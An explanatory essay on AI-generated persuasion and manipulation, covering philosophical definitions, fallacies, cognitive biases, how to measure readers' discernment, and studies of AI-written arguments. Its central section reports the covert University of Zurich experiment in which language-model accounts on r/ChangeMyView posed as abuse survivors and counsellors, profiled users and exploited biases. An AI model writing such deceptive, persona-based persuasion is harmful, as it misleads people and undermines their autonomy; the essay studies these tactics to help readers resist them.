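# AI-written persuasion that exploits reasoning errors, and how readers can be made more resistant

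## How a text can exploit errors in reasoning

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, from advertisements and sermons to closing speeches in court and a friend's advice. Most of it does no harm, but some persuasive texts succeed because readers make a predictable mistake, such as taking a dramatic case for a typical one or a confident tone for knowledge. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write fluent text of this kind on request and at very little cost. Researchers want to know how often AI-written persuasion contains misleading devices, whether those devices change minds, and whether readers can learn to resist them.

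These are separate questions, and distinguishing them requires a few terms from philosophy, logic and psychology that people tend to use interchangeably in everyday speech.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes persuasion from coercion, and divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Coercion uses incentives that nobody could reasonably resist, such as a threat of bodily harm, while persuasion leaves the other person able, at least in theory, to say no. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The reasons also have to suit the audience, so on this view, someone who presents an argument full of technical terms that readers cannot follow is manipulating them.

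Under one definition, AI output is manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. It must work by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases, or by misrepresenting information. And it must be likely to damage people's autonomy in making decisions, or the quality of those decisions.

Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. An advertiser who invents a doctor's endorsement deceives customers. A man who plays on his sister's guilt until she lends him money also manipulates her, but she may not end up believing anything false.

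Whether persuasion is manipulative doesn't depend on whether its result is good or bad. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by excellent reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal and cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The persuasion is rational even though the outcome is harmful. An experiment in which people change their minds therefore shows that they were persuaded, but not necessarily that they were manipulated. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counts manipulative tactics separately and calls the change in people's beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy", because participants may have responded to good reasons as well as to tricks.

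In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short when it is false, and an emotion when it does not fit the situation. Attention falls short when too much of it goes to something that matters little for the choice at hand. The definition covers both deception and the case of the guilty sister. It fits nagging and emotional blackmail less well, because they trick nobody. In 2025, Noggle widened it into the Mistake Account, which holds that manipulation always works by inducing a mistake. Under this account, when the manipulator applies pressure, the mistake is to act against one's own better judgement.

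*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Noggle's own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the main rivals to his view. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The usual objection is that guilt trips and peer pressure are visible and still look like manipulation.

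If manipulation has to be hidden, teaching readers to spot the tactics would be a complete defence, because a tactic they recognise no longer manipulates them. On Noggle's account, a reader can recognise a scare tactic and still be manipulated by it if they go on feeling more fear than the danger warrants, so the teaching would be only a partial defence.

### Where the boundary is in dispute

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach may cite solid research on the benefits of exercise and shame the client about his body in the same conversation, and a text can do both in a single paragraph.

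A newspaper story can describe one patient's severe reaction to a drug vividly and accurately and still mislead readers. If such reactions occur once in a million doses, the story leaves most readers far too worried. If they are common, the same story helps readers grasp a real danger that a percentage alone would leave abstract. Readers can't tell from the story alone which is true, so they need to know how common the reaction is.

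Appeals to fear raise the same difficulty. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets work on the emotions and often tell smokers nothing new, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation notes that they are not obviously manipulative. Smoking is dangerous, so the fear is warranted. El-Sayed and colleagues reserve the word "fearmongering" for exaggerating or inventing dangers, for example by repeating a minor risk until it seems large or presenting an isolated incident as a trend. That seems the right distinction, but no one can apply it without an independent estimate of the danger.

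It is even harder to judge whether framing is manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when the surgeon says that 90% survive than when she says that 10% die, though the two statements are true and equivalent. Some philosophers argue that she cannot be manipulating anyone, since she has to use one framing or the other, or at least give one figure first. The standard reply compares this to a packed underground train. Everyone bumps into everyone, but that does not excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview. Philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make such influence manipulative.

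Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intention. Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator offers bad reasons while knowing they are bad. Others, such as Jason Hanna, ask only whether the reasons are in fact bad. Mills's test is hard to apply to a language model, because it is unclear what it would mean for the model to know that its reasons are bad. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative output by its likely effect on people, regardless of what its source intended. Akbulut and colleagues partly bring intention back by requiring that manipulation "deliberately" get around a person's reasoning.

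### Flaws in arguments and errors in readers

An argument contains a fallacy when its premises do not support its conclusion in the way they appear to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that "seems to be better than it really is". In one of its examples, someone argues that abolishing the petrol tax reduced unemployment because the government abolished the tax in the second quarter and unemployment fell in the fourth. New machinery or foreign demand might explain the fall just as well.

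Few types of argument are bad in every use. "An expert says so" is often a decent reason. The logician Douglas Walton proposed testing it by asking whether the person is really an expert in the subject and was speaking in her professional capacity. If both answers are yes, the argument creates a presumption in favour of the claim, though later information can still overturn it. Similarly, a threat of eviction can give a tenant a real, if unpleasant, reason to join a demonstration, but threatening to evict tenants unless they believe a candidate is the best gives them no evidence about the candidate.

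People rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually give a good enough answer with little effort. Examples include trusting a doctor's word and guarding against losses more keenly than pursuing equal gains. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that under uncertainty, heuristics often lead to better decisions than elaborate analysis does. But they can lead to errors when someone uses them where they do not fit. Psychologists call such an error a cognitive bias if it is systematic, meaning that many people make it in the same direction.

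A fallacy in a text and an error in the reader's reasoning can each occur without the other. An economist who is unpersuaded by the petrol tax argument has made no error, but the argument is still bad. A patient may choose differently after hearing "90% survive", although the surgeon has offered no argument and so no fallacy. Vasco Correia links particular biases to particular fallacies. For example, a person who wants to be right looks at only part of the evidence and then generalises too hastily from it. Paul Thagard thinks the link is weak, because people mostly draw conclusions through fast, partly unconscious processes that involve emotion as well as words, and pointing out a fallacy in a written argument does not change those processes. He compares correcting such errors to psychotherapy. If he is right, a course in logic will protect readers less than its teachers hope, although a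 logician can fairly answer that what makes an inference mistaken is a separate question from what caused it.

A bias trigger is a feature of a text that is likely to set off a particular bias in a reader. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) presents a codebook of nine such triggers for news articles and stresses that wording alone does not identify them. For example, a quotation from an expert may stand in for missing evidence, or it may sum up evidence that the article gives later. The codebook leaves out some well-known biases because they depend on the reader. One is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever agrees with one's existing views, which cannot be identified from a passage without knowing what the reader already believes.

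### A true number that misleads

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A woman with no symptoms tests positive. How likely is she to have the disease?

Many people answer 95%. Counting heads gives a different result. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and all of them test positive. The other 99,900 are healthy, and 5% of those, or 4,995, test positive as well. That makes 5,095 positive results, of which 100 are correct, so the chance of illness is a little under 2%. In the notation of probability:

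$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.02$$

The mistake is to think that because 5% of healthy people test positive, only 5% of people who test positive are healthy. Almost everyone who tests positive is healthy, because healthy people far outnumber ill people in the population. Psychologists call the share of ill people in the population the base rate, and the tendency to overlook it base-rate neglect.

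Medical training offers limited protection. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that when Casscells and colleagues put almost the same question to a group of physicians, 18% gave the correct answer of 2%, and 45% answered 95%. The question contained no argument, so here too the bias appeared without a fallacy. Johnson and Tubau add that neglect of the base rate cannot explain every error, because people's errors vary with how the answer is requested, and some people err in the opposite direction by reporting only the base rate. Wording matters a great deal. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby described the same situation in whole numbers of people and asked for a count, 72% answered correctly.

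The shortcut behind the wrong answer, treating a positive result as a sign of likely illness, is also reasonable in some settings. A doctor who tests only patients with suggestive symptoms may be working with a group in which 1 in 10 is ill. Among 100,000 such patients, the same test would produce 10,000 true positives and 4,500 false ones, so a positive result would mean a 69% chance of illness. The shortcut serves that doctor fairly well, but it fails when someone applies it to screening the general public.

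A company that sells the test could write a misleading leaflet in three ways. It could print both the prevalence of the disease (1 in 1,000) and the test's false positive rate (5%) and leave the arithmetic to the customer. Every word would be true, but many customers would still overestimate the chance that a positive result means they are ill. It could leave out the prevalence, and then even a statistician could not work out that chance from the leaflet. Or it could add the sentence "a positive result therefore means a 95% chance that you are ill", which is a false conclusion drawn from a fallacy. All three leaflets can leave the customer with the same false belief, but a fact-checker would object only to the last.

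### True sentences, chosen to mislead

A text can mislead readers by leaving things out. For example, of ten equally good studies on whether a food supplement improves memory, three might find that it does and seven that it does not. An article could describe the three favourable studies accurately, with correct figures and proper references, and never mention the other seven.

Suppose ten studies have tested a supplement, three had favourable results, and a writer describes only those three. Every sentence in his article is true, and a reader who concludes that the supplement works has reasoned quite well from what she has seen. Her one weak step is to assume, without noticing, that he showed her a fair sample. If he had picked three studies at random, the chance of getting all three favourable ones would have been 1 in 120, so she would have been right to take the results seriously. Because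 he chose the studies for their results, she can learn almost nothing from them about the other seven.

The word "equally" matters in this example, because leaving out the seven unfavourable studies would have been good judgement if they had been badly run. All writing leaves something out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation raises the worry that even a plain nutrition label may steer people by what it includes. A reasonable test is whether the missing material would have changed a careful reader's conclusion, as it plainly would here.

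El-Sayed and colleagues call this cherry-picking and classify it as a change to the "choice environment", the way someone arranges the information and options in front of a person. They rate such changes as an intermediate risk, below deception, but admit that their ranking is "not an exact science". The rating looks too mild for the ten studies, since the reader ends up with a belief as false as one she would have got from a lie. Cherry-picking is also unusually hard to detect. A careful reader can find the error in the test leaflet that gives both figures by doing the sum, but nothing in the supplement article reveals the problem, however critically she rereads it, so she has to check other sources.

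### How to tell whether a defence works

A defence might be a lesson, a warning label or software that highlights suspect passages. Testing only whether it makes people reject more manipulative texts is not enough, because someone who has become suspicious of everything will also pass.

Suppose readers judge 100 manipulative passages and 100 sound ones, and flag 70 of the manipulative ones and 30 of the sound ones. After training, they flag 80 and 30. Their discernment, the ability to tell misleading material from sound material, has improved because they catch more manipulation without raising more false alarms. If they had flagged 80 and 40 instead, the difference would still be 40 points, and they would only have become more inclined to flag passages of both kinds.

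Researchers often summarise such results with two statistics. The F1 score measures how well a set of labels matches the correct ones. It is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of twice the correct flags, the false alarms and the misses, and it runs from 0 to 1. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of judgements agree beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The values for the readers above are as follows.

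| | Manipulative passages flagged | Sound passages flagged | Gap | F1 | Kappa against the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 30 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Better discernment | 80 | 30 | 50 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| More suspicion only | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

F1 rises in the last row even though the readers have become no better at telling the passages apart. A reader who flagged all 200 passages would score 0.67. F1 is useful for software, but a higher score does not by itself show that a reader's judgement has improved.

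Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most items, if the thing they are looking for is rare. Fettach and De Bie had two annotators read 50 articles for appeals to popularity. One found them in three articles and the other in four, and they agreed on 45 of the 50, or 90%. Kappa was only 0.23, because two people who each mark so few articles would agree on about 87% of all the articles by chance.

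As with the medical test, most of the flags readers raise can be false when manipulation is rare. If only 100 passages in 1,000 are manipulative, readers who flag 70% of those and 30% of the rest will raise 70 correct flags and 270 false ones. If they become more suspicious and flag 80% and 40%, they will raise 80 correct flags and 360 false ones. Most text outside the laboratory is probably honest, so added suspicion falls mainly on honest writers.

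Efforts to protect people from misinformation may also make them doubt true information. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 review of inoculation (showing people a weakened misleading argument together with its refutation), therefore measures discernment as the difference between people's ratings of real information and of misinformation. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024) reports survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, which found signs that fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation made people warier of true information as well as false. Teaching people about fallacies may have a similar effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fallacies, David Hitchcock complains that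 students who learn lists of fallacies start to see them where there are none, and J. Anthony Blair replies that this need not happen if the teacher explains which standard each fallacy breaks.

Readers also lean towards doubt without training. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pools data from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. They rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by about 1.1 standard deviations, and were somewhat better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones. The false items had all failed a fact-check, so the result is weak evidence of how people would judge an article like the one on the food supplement, which would pass one.

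Some of the scepticism that studies report may come from their design. In its 2025 consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, the American Psychological Association accepts that any intervention may cause some general distrust of news, but notes that the proportion of false items in a study can affect the result. Participants who see mostly false items may reasonably become more doubtful. A fair test therefore needs plenty of sound material, including passages that superficially resemble manipulative ones, such as a justified warning or a well-supported quotation from an expert.

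### What language models change

Every device described so far is older than computers, but a person who wants a hundred versions of the supplement article can now generate them with a language model instead of writing them or paying someone who can. Language models can also produce false or nonsensical text in a confident, authoritative tone, so good prose has become a less reliable sign that the writer knows the subject.

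El-Sayed and colleagues see three further reasons to treat conversation with an AI system as a new kind of risk. The system can adjust its approach to each reply. Over many exchanges, it can persuade someone in steps too small to notice. Humans also review at most a fraction of what such systems write, whereas an editor usually checks an advertisement or a newspaper column.

Adapting a message to its reader is not manipulative in itself. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of recommending the train to one traveller because it is fast and to another because it pollutes less. Each traveller hears a true reason that matters to him. But a system that has inferred which reasons matter to a person may also have inferred what that person fears, and anxious readers are easier to frighten.

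## Covert AI comments on a Reddit debate forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried this kind of tailoring on people who did not know that a machine was writing to them. The researchers ran accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, and posted comments written by language models. Members of the forum post an opinion that they accept may be flawed, and others argue against it. A member who changes their mind, even partly, gives the commenter a "delta" (∆), so the researchers could measure persuasion by counting deltas.

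### How the accounts worked

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short draft that they later withdrew. Their software discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to three conditions. In the "generic" condition, the models received only the post. In the "personalization" condition, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the comments came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

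For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies. Another model compared the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. A researcher read every comment to check that it was not harmful.

Many of the comments used invented personas. The CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the post in which the moderators told the forum about the experiment, lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

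According to the draft, no member of the forum ever raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments. But Reddit's own systems caught most of the accounts. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reported that the researchers told the forum they had started with 34 accounts and that Reddit had "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The remaining 13 seem to have posted 10 to 15 comments a day between them.

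### Disclosure and withdrawal

The researchers informed the moderators in March 2025, after finishing the experiment, and the moderators informed the forum on 26 April. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content, and the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" the ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

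The university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch, a website that reports on research misconduct, found that they had not followed it. The researchers replied that people who know they are in an experiment do not behave as they would towards a covert persuader. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed. An old discussion cannot show how its participants would have reacted to a new comment, so the researchers had a reason to want a live test, but this did not justify running one without permission.

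The university gave the study's leader a formal warning but at first defended publication. It called the risks "minimal" and the insights important in a reply quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). By 30 April, a spokeswoman had told reporters that the researchers had decided not to publish, and public access to the draft had ended. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

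### The unpublished claim of success

In their draft, the researchers claimed that 18% of the personalised comments won a delta, along with 17% of the generic ones and 9% of the community-aligned ones. Human comments that replied directly to a post won one about 3% of the time, so the AI comments would have been three to six times as persuasive. These are the researchers' claims about their own experiment and are still unpublished, and there are several reasons to treat them with caution.

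One problem is missing data. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded every post that was later deleted, which left 478. If people were more likely to delete a post when nobody had persuaded them, discarding those posts would have inflated the success rate. But this probably does not explain the whole gap. Assuming the three conditions were about equal in size, the 478 comments earned roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the comments on deleted posts had earned one, the rate would have been 70 in 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than double the human figure.

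The comparison with human commenters is also uneven. Each AI comment was selected from 16 attempts, while the human average included even hasty comments. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI accounts with individual members, and reported that the personalised comments did better than 98% of "experts", people who had already earned many deltas. But most human commenters presumably argue as themselves, whereas the AI accounts could claim any life story that suited the argument. Posters also award deltas publicly, during a conversation, and nobody checked whether they still held their new views a week later.

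Profiling people from their posting history, the part of the experiment that caused the most alarm, made little measurable difference. The personalised and generic rates differ by about one percentage point, and their 95% confidence intervals (13% to 25% and 12% to 23%) overlap almost completely. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from profiling, but it gives no good evidence of one.

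Results from this forum may not carry over to people who have not asked for an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) reports a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 participants in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy. Their attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations.

### What the comments contained

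After the disclosure, the moderators released an archive of the AI comments with Reddit's permission. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed its 1,532 comments, which had a median length of 226 words. The archive is probably incomplete, since The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that 1,783 were posted. The archive also doesn't show which model or condition produced each comment.

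Jaidka and Ahmed looked for eight cognitive biases, using definitions from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A comment could receive several labels, and the average was about two.

| Bias | What had to be present | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Availability heuristic | A vivid, emotional or recent case that supports a claim about how common or likely something is | 43.8% |
| Representativeness heuristic | A judgement that something is likely because it fits a stereotype, resembles a typical case or makes a coherent story | 40.5% |
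| Attribute substitution | An easier question answered in place of a harder one, with both identifiable | 40.4% |
| Illusion of validity | A prediction or causal claim made with more certainty than the evidence warrants | 27.2% |
| Confirmation bias | Clear suppression or dismissal of evidence against the writer's claim | 24.4% |
| Law of small numbers | A general conclusion drawn from one or a few cases | 20.4% |
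| Affect heuristic | An emotional or moral appeal that replaces reasoning | 19.8% |
| Base-rate neglect | A known frequency ignored or discounted in favour of an individual case | 1.4% |

Suppose people are arguing about whether children should walk to school alone. A commenter who describes one recent kidnapping and concludes that kidnappings are common is relying on availability. Another relies on representativeness, thinking that a man standing by the school gate is probably a kidnapper because he looks like one. A third, asked whether banning children from walking alone would reduce injuries, replies that loving parents walk with their children. This is attribute substitution, because the commenter has answered a question about what parents ought to do instead of the one about injuries. A father applies the law of small numbers when he writes that walking alone is safe for every child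 because his two sons walked to school for years without trouble. His comment would not have counted if he had mentioned his sons without drawing a general conclusion.

Under the rules, a comment that describes a bias in someone else's reasoning also does not count as showing that bias. Emotional language alongside a sound argument does not count as the affect heuristic, one-sided advocacy alone does not count as confirmation bias, and a claim hedged with "probably" or "I think" does not count as an illusion of validity. Anecdotes or strong feeling were therefore not enough for Jaidka and Ahmed to count a comment as showing a bias.

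Even so, assigning the labels takes a good deal of judgement. One comment accused a poster of advocating "a kind of intellectual aristocracy". Its supposed author claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who could explain social issues better than most political analysts. The comment received the labels for availability, representativeness and affect. Whether its reasoning is bad depends on what the example of the workers is meant to prove. If the poster had claimed that no manual worker understands politics, a few exceptions would refute the claim, though they would be poor evidence that such workers are common.

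The very low figure for base-rate neglect probably reflects the labeling rule more than how often the comments made the error. Jaidka and Ahmed applied the label only where the context included information about the base rate, so it usually would not cover a comment that told a vivid story and never mentioned how often such things happen. It also would not cover the medical-test leaflet that leaves out how rare the disease is.

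### Claims to identity and authority

Jaidka and Ahmed found references to identity in 67.2% of the comments. In 42.9%, the supposed author claimed an identity of their own, such as a profession, a nationality or having survived something. Language models wrote the comments, so these claims were false. They are the clearest evidence of deception in the archive.

Of the comments, 46.1% "targeted" an identity, which Jaidka and Ahmed define as referring to a characteristic of the person addressed. In their published examples, the words given this label include "teenagers", in a comment about teenagers and mental health, and "American tourists", in one about relations between the United States and Europe. Those words may just have been the topic, so the figure does not mean that nearly half the comments used a model's guesses about the poster.

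Claims to authority appeared in nearly all the comments. The most common kind referred to outside sources such as laws or research (74.8%), followed by claims of personal experience (64.7%) and appeals to what people generally believe or expect (15.5%). Institutional positions came up in 6.5% of comments and formal credentials in only 3.9%, so the fake trauma counsellor was less typical than press coverage might suggest.

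The two most common kinds, references to sources and personal experience, raise different problems. Citing a law or a study is good practice if the source exists and supports the claim, but Jaidka and Ahmed counted the references without reporting whether they were accurate. The personal experiences were invented, so there is less to check.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Llama 3.3, a language model made by Meta, labelled all 1,532 comments, some of which had been written by an older and larger Llama model. Using a model for this is sensible if people check its work properly, but the check here was weaker than the reported figures suggest.

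Jaidka and Ahmed had the model label 400 test cases, 50 for each bias. Two annotators found recurring mistakes in the results, such as flagging writers who were only describing someone else's bias. Jaidka and Ahmed then rewrote the definitions and tested the model again on the same 400 cases. This time its labels closely matched the annotators', with kappas of 0.895 and 0.920. But the new definitions had been written to fix errors in those same cases, so the test doesn't show how well the model would label new ones. Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that the accuracy figures are an upper bound.

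The annotators also saw the model's label for each case and marked it right or wrong, rather than labeling the case from scratch. Jaidka and Ahmed then scored the model against these corrected labels. People who see a plausible answer first tend to accept it. This seems to have happened with attribute substitution, where the model and both annotators agreed on all 50 cases, even though careful readers differ on whether a comment has dodged a hard question. Agreement was lowest for the affect heuristic, where the annotators were more inclined than the model to treat emotional content as biased.

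The percentages still have some value despite these problems. Errors of a few points would make the ranking of availability, representativeness and attribute substitution unreliable, but they would not easily close the 16-point gap between those three and confirmation bias.

That gap matters because Jaidka and Ahmed's abstract singles out "confirmation bias, representativeness, and availability". In their table, confirmation bias ranks fifth, and attribute substitution, which the abstract omits, appears in far more comments. Their discussion repeats the emphasis and describes the arguments as built around what readers already believed. That would be odd on this forum, where a direct reply to a post has to challenge the poster's view. A comment written to persuade the poster was therefore mostly telling them things they did not believe. It might have appealed to onlookers who already disagreed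 with the post, but nobody recorded what the onlookers thought.

Confirmation bias probably cannot be found in a text, and Fettach and De Bie's codebook leaves it out because it depends on the reader. Jaidka and Ahmed's rule instead picks out writers who suppress or dismiss contrary evidence. That is a real fault, but it is closer to cherry-picking and just as hard to detect from the text alone.

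### Whether the comments were unusual, or effective

People argue from anecdotes too, so testing whether the AI comments relied on biases more than human ones do would require labelling human replies from the same threads under the same rules, preferably without knowing who wrote which. Jaidka and Ahmed did not label any human comments for biases. They compared authority claims and disagreement with figures from earlier studies of the forum, and concluded that the AI comments cited outside sources and disagreed much more often than people do. The comparison is suggestive, but the earlier studies covered different comments, and the forum's rule on direct replies largely explains why 93.3% of the AI comments contained disagreement. Jaidka and Ahmed call a comparison within the same threads a priority for future work.

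The analysis also does not show whether the bias triggers persuaded anyone, because it does not compare comments' labels with whether they won deltas. It is also unclear from the labels whether the models chose these devices because they work. Each published comment had won a tournament judged by another model, so the devices may partly reflect how that model judged. At least some of the accounts also ran on instructions to disregard ethical implications, and the same models might write differently without those instructions.

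The false identities may also explain any success the comments had. A poster who gave weight to a supposed abuse survivor's story did not necessarily reason badly, since first-hand testimony is good evidence when it is true. The poster was wrong about who wrote the comment, and could not have discovered this from its wording. The story also would not have counted as exploiting availability or the law of small numbers unless it came with a general claim about how common such experiences are.

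## Whether readers notice bad reasoning in AI-written text

A careful reader can see from the text alone that an argument's conclusion does not follow, but cannot tell from a comment's wording that a life story is made up. Two experiments tested how well people notice bad arguments in text from language models. In one, models added emotional wording to arguments that were already bad. In the other, a model gave people reasons to believe false news and to reject true news.

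### Adding emotion to bad arguments

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, took their material from an existing collection of about 2,500 fallacious arguments, which came from educational websites. They used the five most frequent types and gave their readers a definition and an example of each, along these lines:

| Fallacy | What goes wrong | Example |
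|---|---|---|
| Faulty generalisation | One or a few cases support a claim about all cases | I met a tall man who loved cheese, so all tall people like cheese |
| False causality | One thing happens after another, and the arguer concludes that the first caused the second | It rains every time I wash my car, so washing it affects the weather |
| Circular claim | The reason only restates the conclusion | She is a wonderful writer because she writes so well |
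| Ad populum | Many people believe something, so it must be right | Everyone should like coffee, because 95% of teachers do |
| Ad hominem | An attack on a person takes the place of an answer to what they say | Our new maths teacher can't know much, because she is fat |

The researchers then asked language models to give the arguments an emotional tone without changing the reasoning. Each new version was meant to evoke one of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, enjoyment, sadness or surprise) and used one of three methods. For storytelling, the model added a sentence with a personal anecdote, and for imagery, a sentence that invited readers to picture a scene. For loaded words, it changed only the wording, so an argument about being overweight became one about being "sadly overweight" and having a "heartbreakingly shortened lifespan". Chen and colleagues do not treat emotion as a fallacy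 in itself.

In a trial, the researchers also tested a fourth method, sensory description, but dropped it because it altered the underlying reasoning in about a quarter of cases. Loaded words also altered the reasoning, but only with models that the researchers then left out of the main study.

Even a faithful rewrite can change how good an argument is. One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. A model added a sentence about the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room, which gives some reason to want one, while the original gave none. In another case, a model changed the claim that people who don't like K-pop are racist to one about people who "hate" it, which is slightly less absurd. Readers who found less wrong with these versions may have been right to do so.

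The finished set contained 200 original arguments (40 of each type) and four rewritten versions of each, for a total of 1,000. Three people read each batch of 50. They were native English speakers from the United States or Britain with some higher education. The researchers paid them through Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. For each argument, readers chose one of the five fallacies or "none", rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5, and named the emotion they felt most strongly.

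### How far detection fell

Readers' choices had an average F1 score across fallacy types of 0.563 on the original arguments and about 0.48 on the rewritten ones, a relative drop of 14.5%. The share of arguments that readers called fallacious at all fell less, from about 91% to 86%.

A reader has to name the right fallacy to do well on F1, but only has to notice that something is wrong to count towards the 91%. One argument in the study was that mobile phones should be banned because a man called John texted, got into his car, sped off and "obviously caused a disaster". One reader might object that nobody has shown that the phone caused anything, and choose false causality. Another might object that a single bad driver is no basis for a general ban, and choose faulty generalisation. Both have noticed the bad reasoning, but only one of them will be marked correct. The drop in F1 is therefore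 partly because emotional wording makes fallacies harder to name, which matters less to someone who is only deciding whether to believe an argument.

The fall from 91% to 86% is closer to the practical question but harder to interpret. Every argument was fallacious, so a reader who suspected all of them would have scored 100%. The readers also knew that they were looking for fallacies and had just taken a short quiz on them, averaging 3.81 out of 5. Without sound arguments for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the rewriting hid the flaws or only made readers less suspicious, perhaps because a lively anecdote looks less like a textbook exercise. Suspicion alone would not help readers name the right fallacy, so F1 is better evidence that the rewriting affected their judgement.

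Neither drop is firmly established. Chen and colleagues report no significance test for either. If each argument counts as a separate observation, the 95% interval around the five-point fall runs from almost zero to nearly ten points. Readers also disagreed considerably about which fallacy to choose. The average kappa was 0.30, and batches ranged from 0.01 to 0.59.

Chen and colleagues single out loaded words as the most harmful method. That was true for three of their four models, and the lowest score (0.380) came from loaded words written by Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Averaged over the four models, though, storytelling scored slightly lower (0.468) than loaded words (0.473) and imagery (0.505). Loaded words did about as much harm as storytelling while adding far less text, an average of four or five words per argument in the trial compared with about 25.

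Across the whole set, versions that added more text tended to reduce detection less. Chen and colleagues suggest that an extra sentence leaves the original argument intact, whereas loaded words appear throughout the argument and obscure it. This is plausible, but the correlation behind it (0.62) is based on only eight groups of arguments, and one that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

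### Little gain in persuasion

The rewriting raised convincingness by only 0.04 standard deviations. Few readers found the arguments convincing in any version. Readers chose "not convincing at all" for 59% of their ratings, and the average rating was 1.67 out of 5. Arguments with loaded words were harder for readers to classify but slightly less convincing than the originals, so wording can evidently obscure a flaw without making an argument more persuasive.

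Readers were much less convinced when they noticed a flaw. They rated arguments about 0.9 standard deviations above the average when they chose "none", and near or below the average when they saw a fallacy. This may explain why the overall effect was so small. If missing a flaw makes an argument about one standard deviation more convincing, a five-percentage-point fall in detection should raise the average rating by about 0.05 standard deviations, close to what the researchers measured.

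The causation could also be reversed. Someone who already thinks ferrets make good pets may not look very hard for a mistake in an argument that they do.

The same problem affects the study's most quotable result, which is about fear. Readers who reported fear had an F1 of 0.283, compared with 0.437 for those who reported no particular emotion. Readers who reported sadness also scored low (0.337), while those who reported anger (0.501) or enjoyment (0.528) scored highest. The difference between fear and no emotion was statistically significant (p = 0.023), and the difference between sadness and no emotion narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

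These results do not establish that fear stops people from thinking, because the researchers did not assign emotions to readers, and the models often failed to produce the intended emotion. Missing the flaw in an alarming argument may instead cause the fear, since a reader who sees the flaw has no reason to be afraid. Readers reported feeling any emotion for only about half the arguments, and fear was the rarest answer, so its score is based on the fewest judgements.

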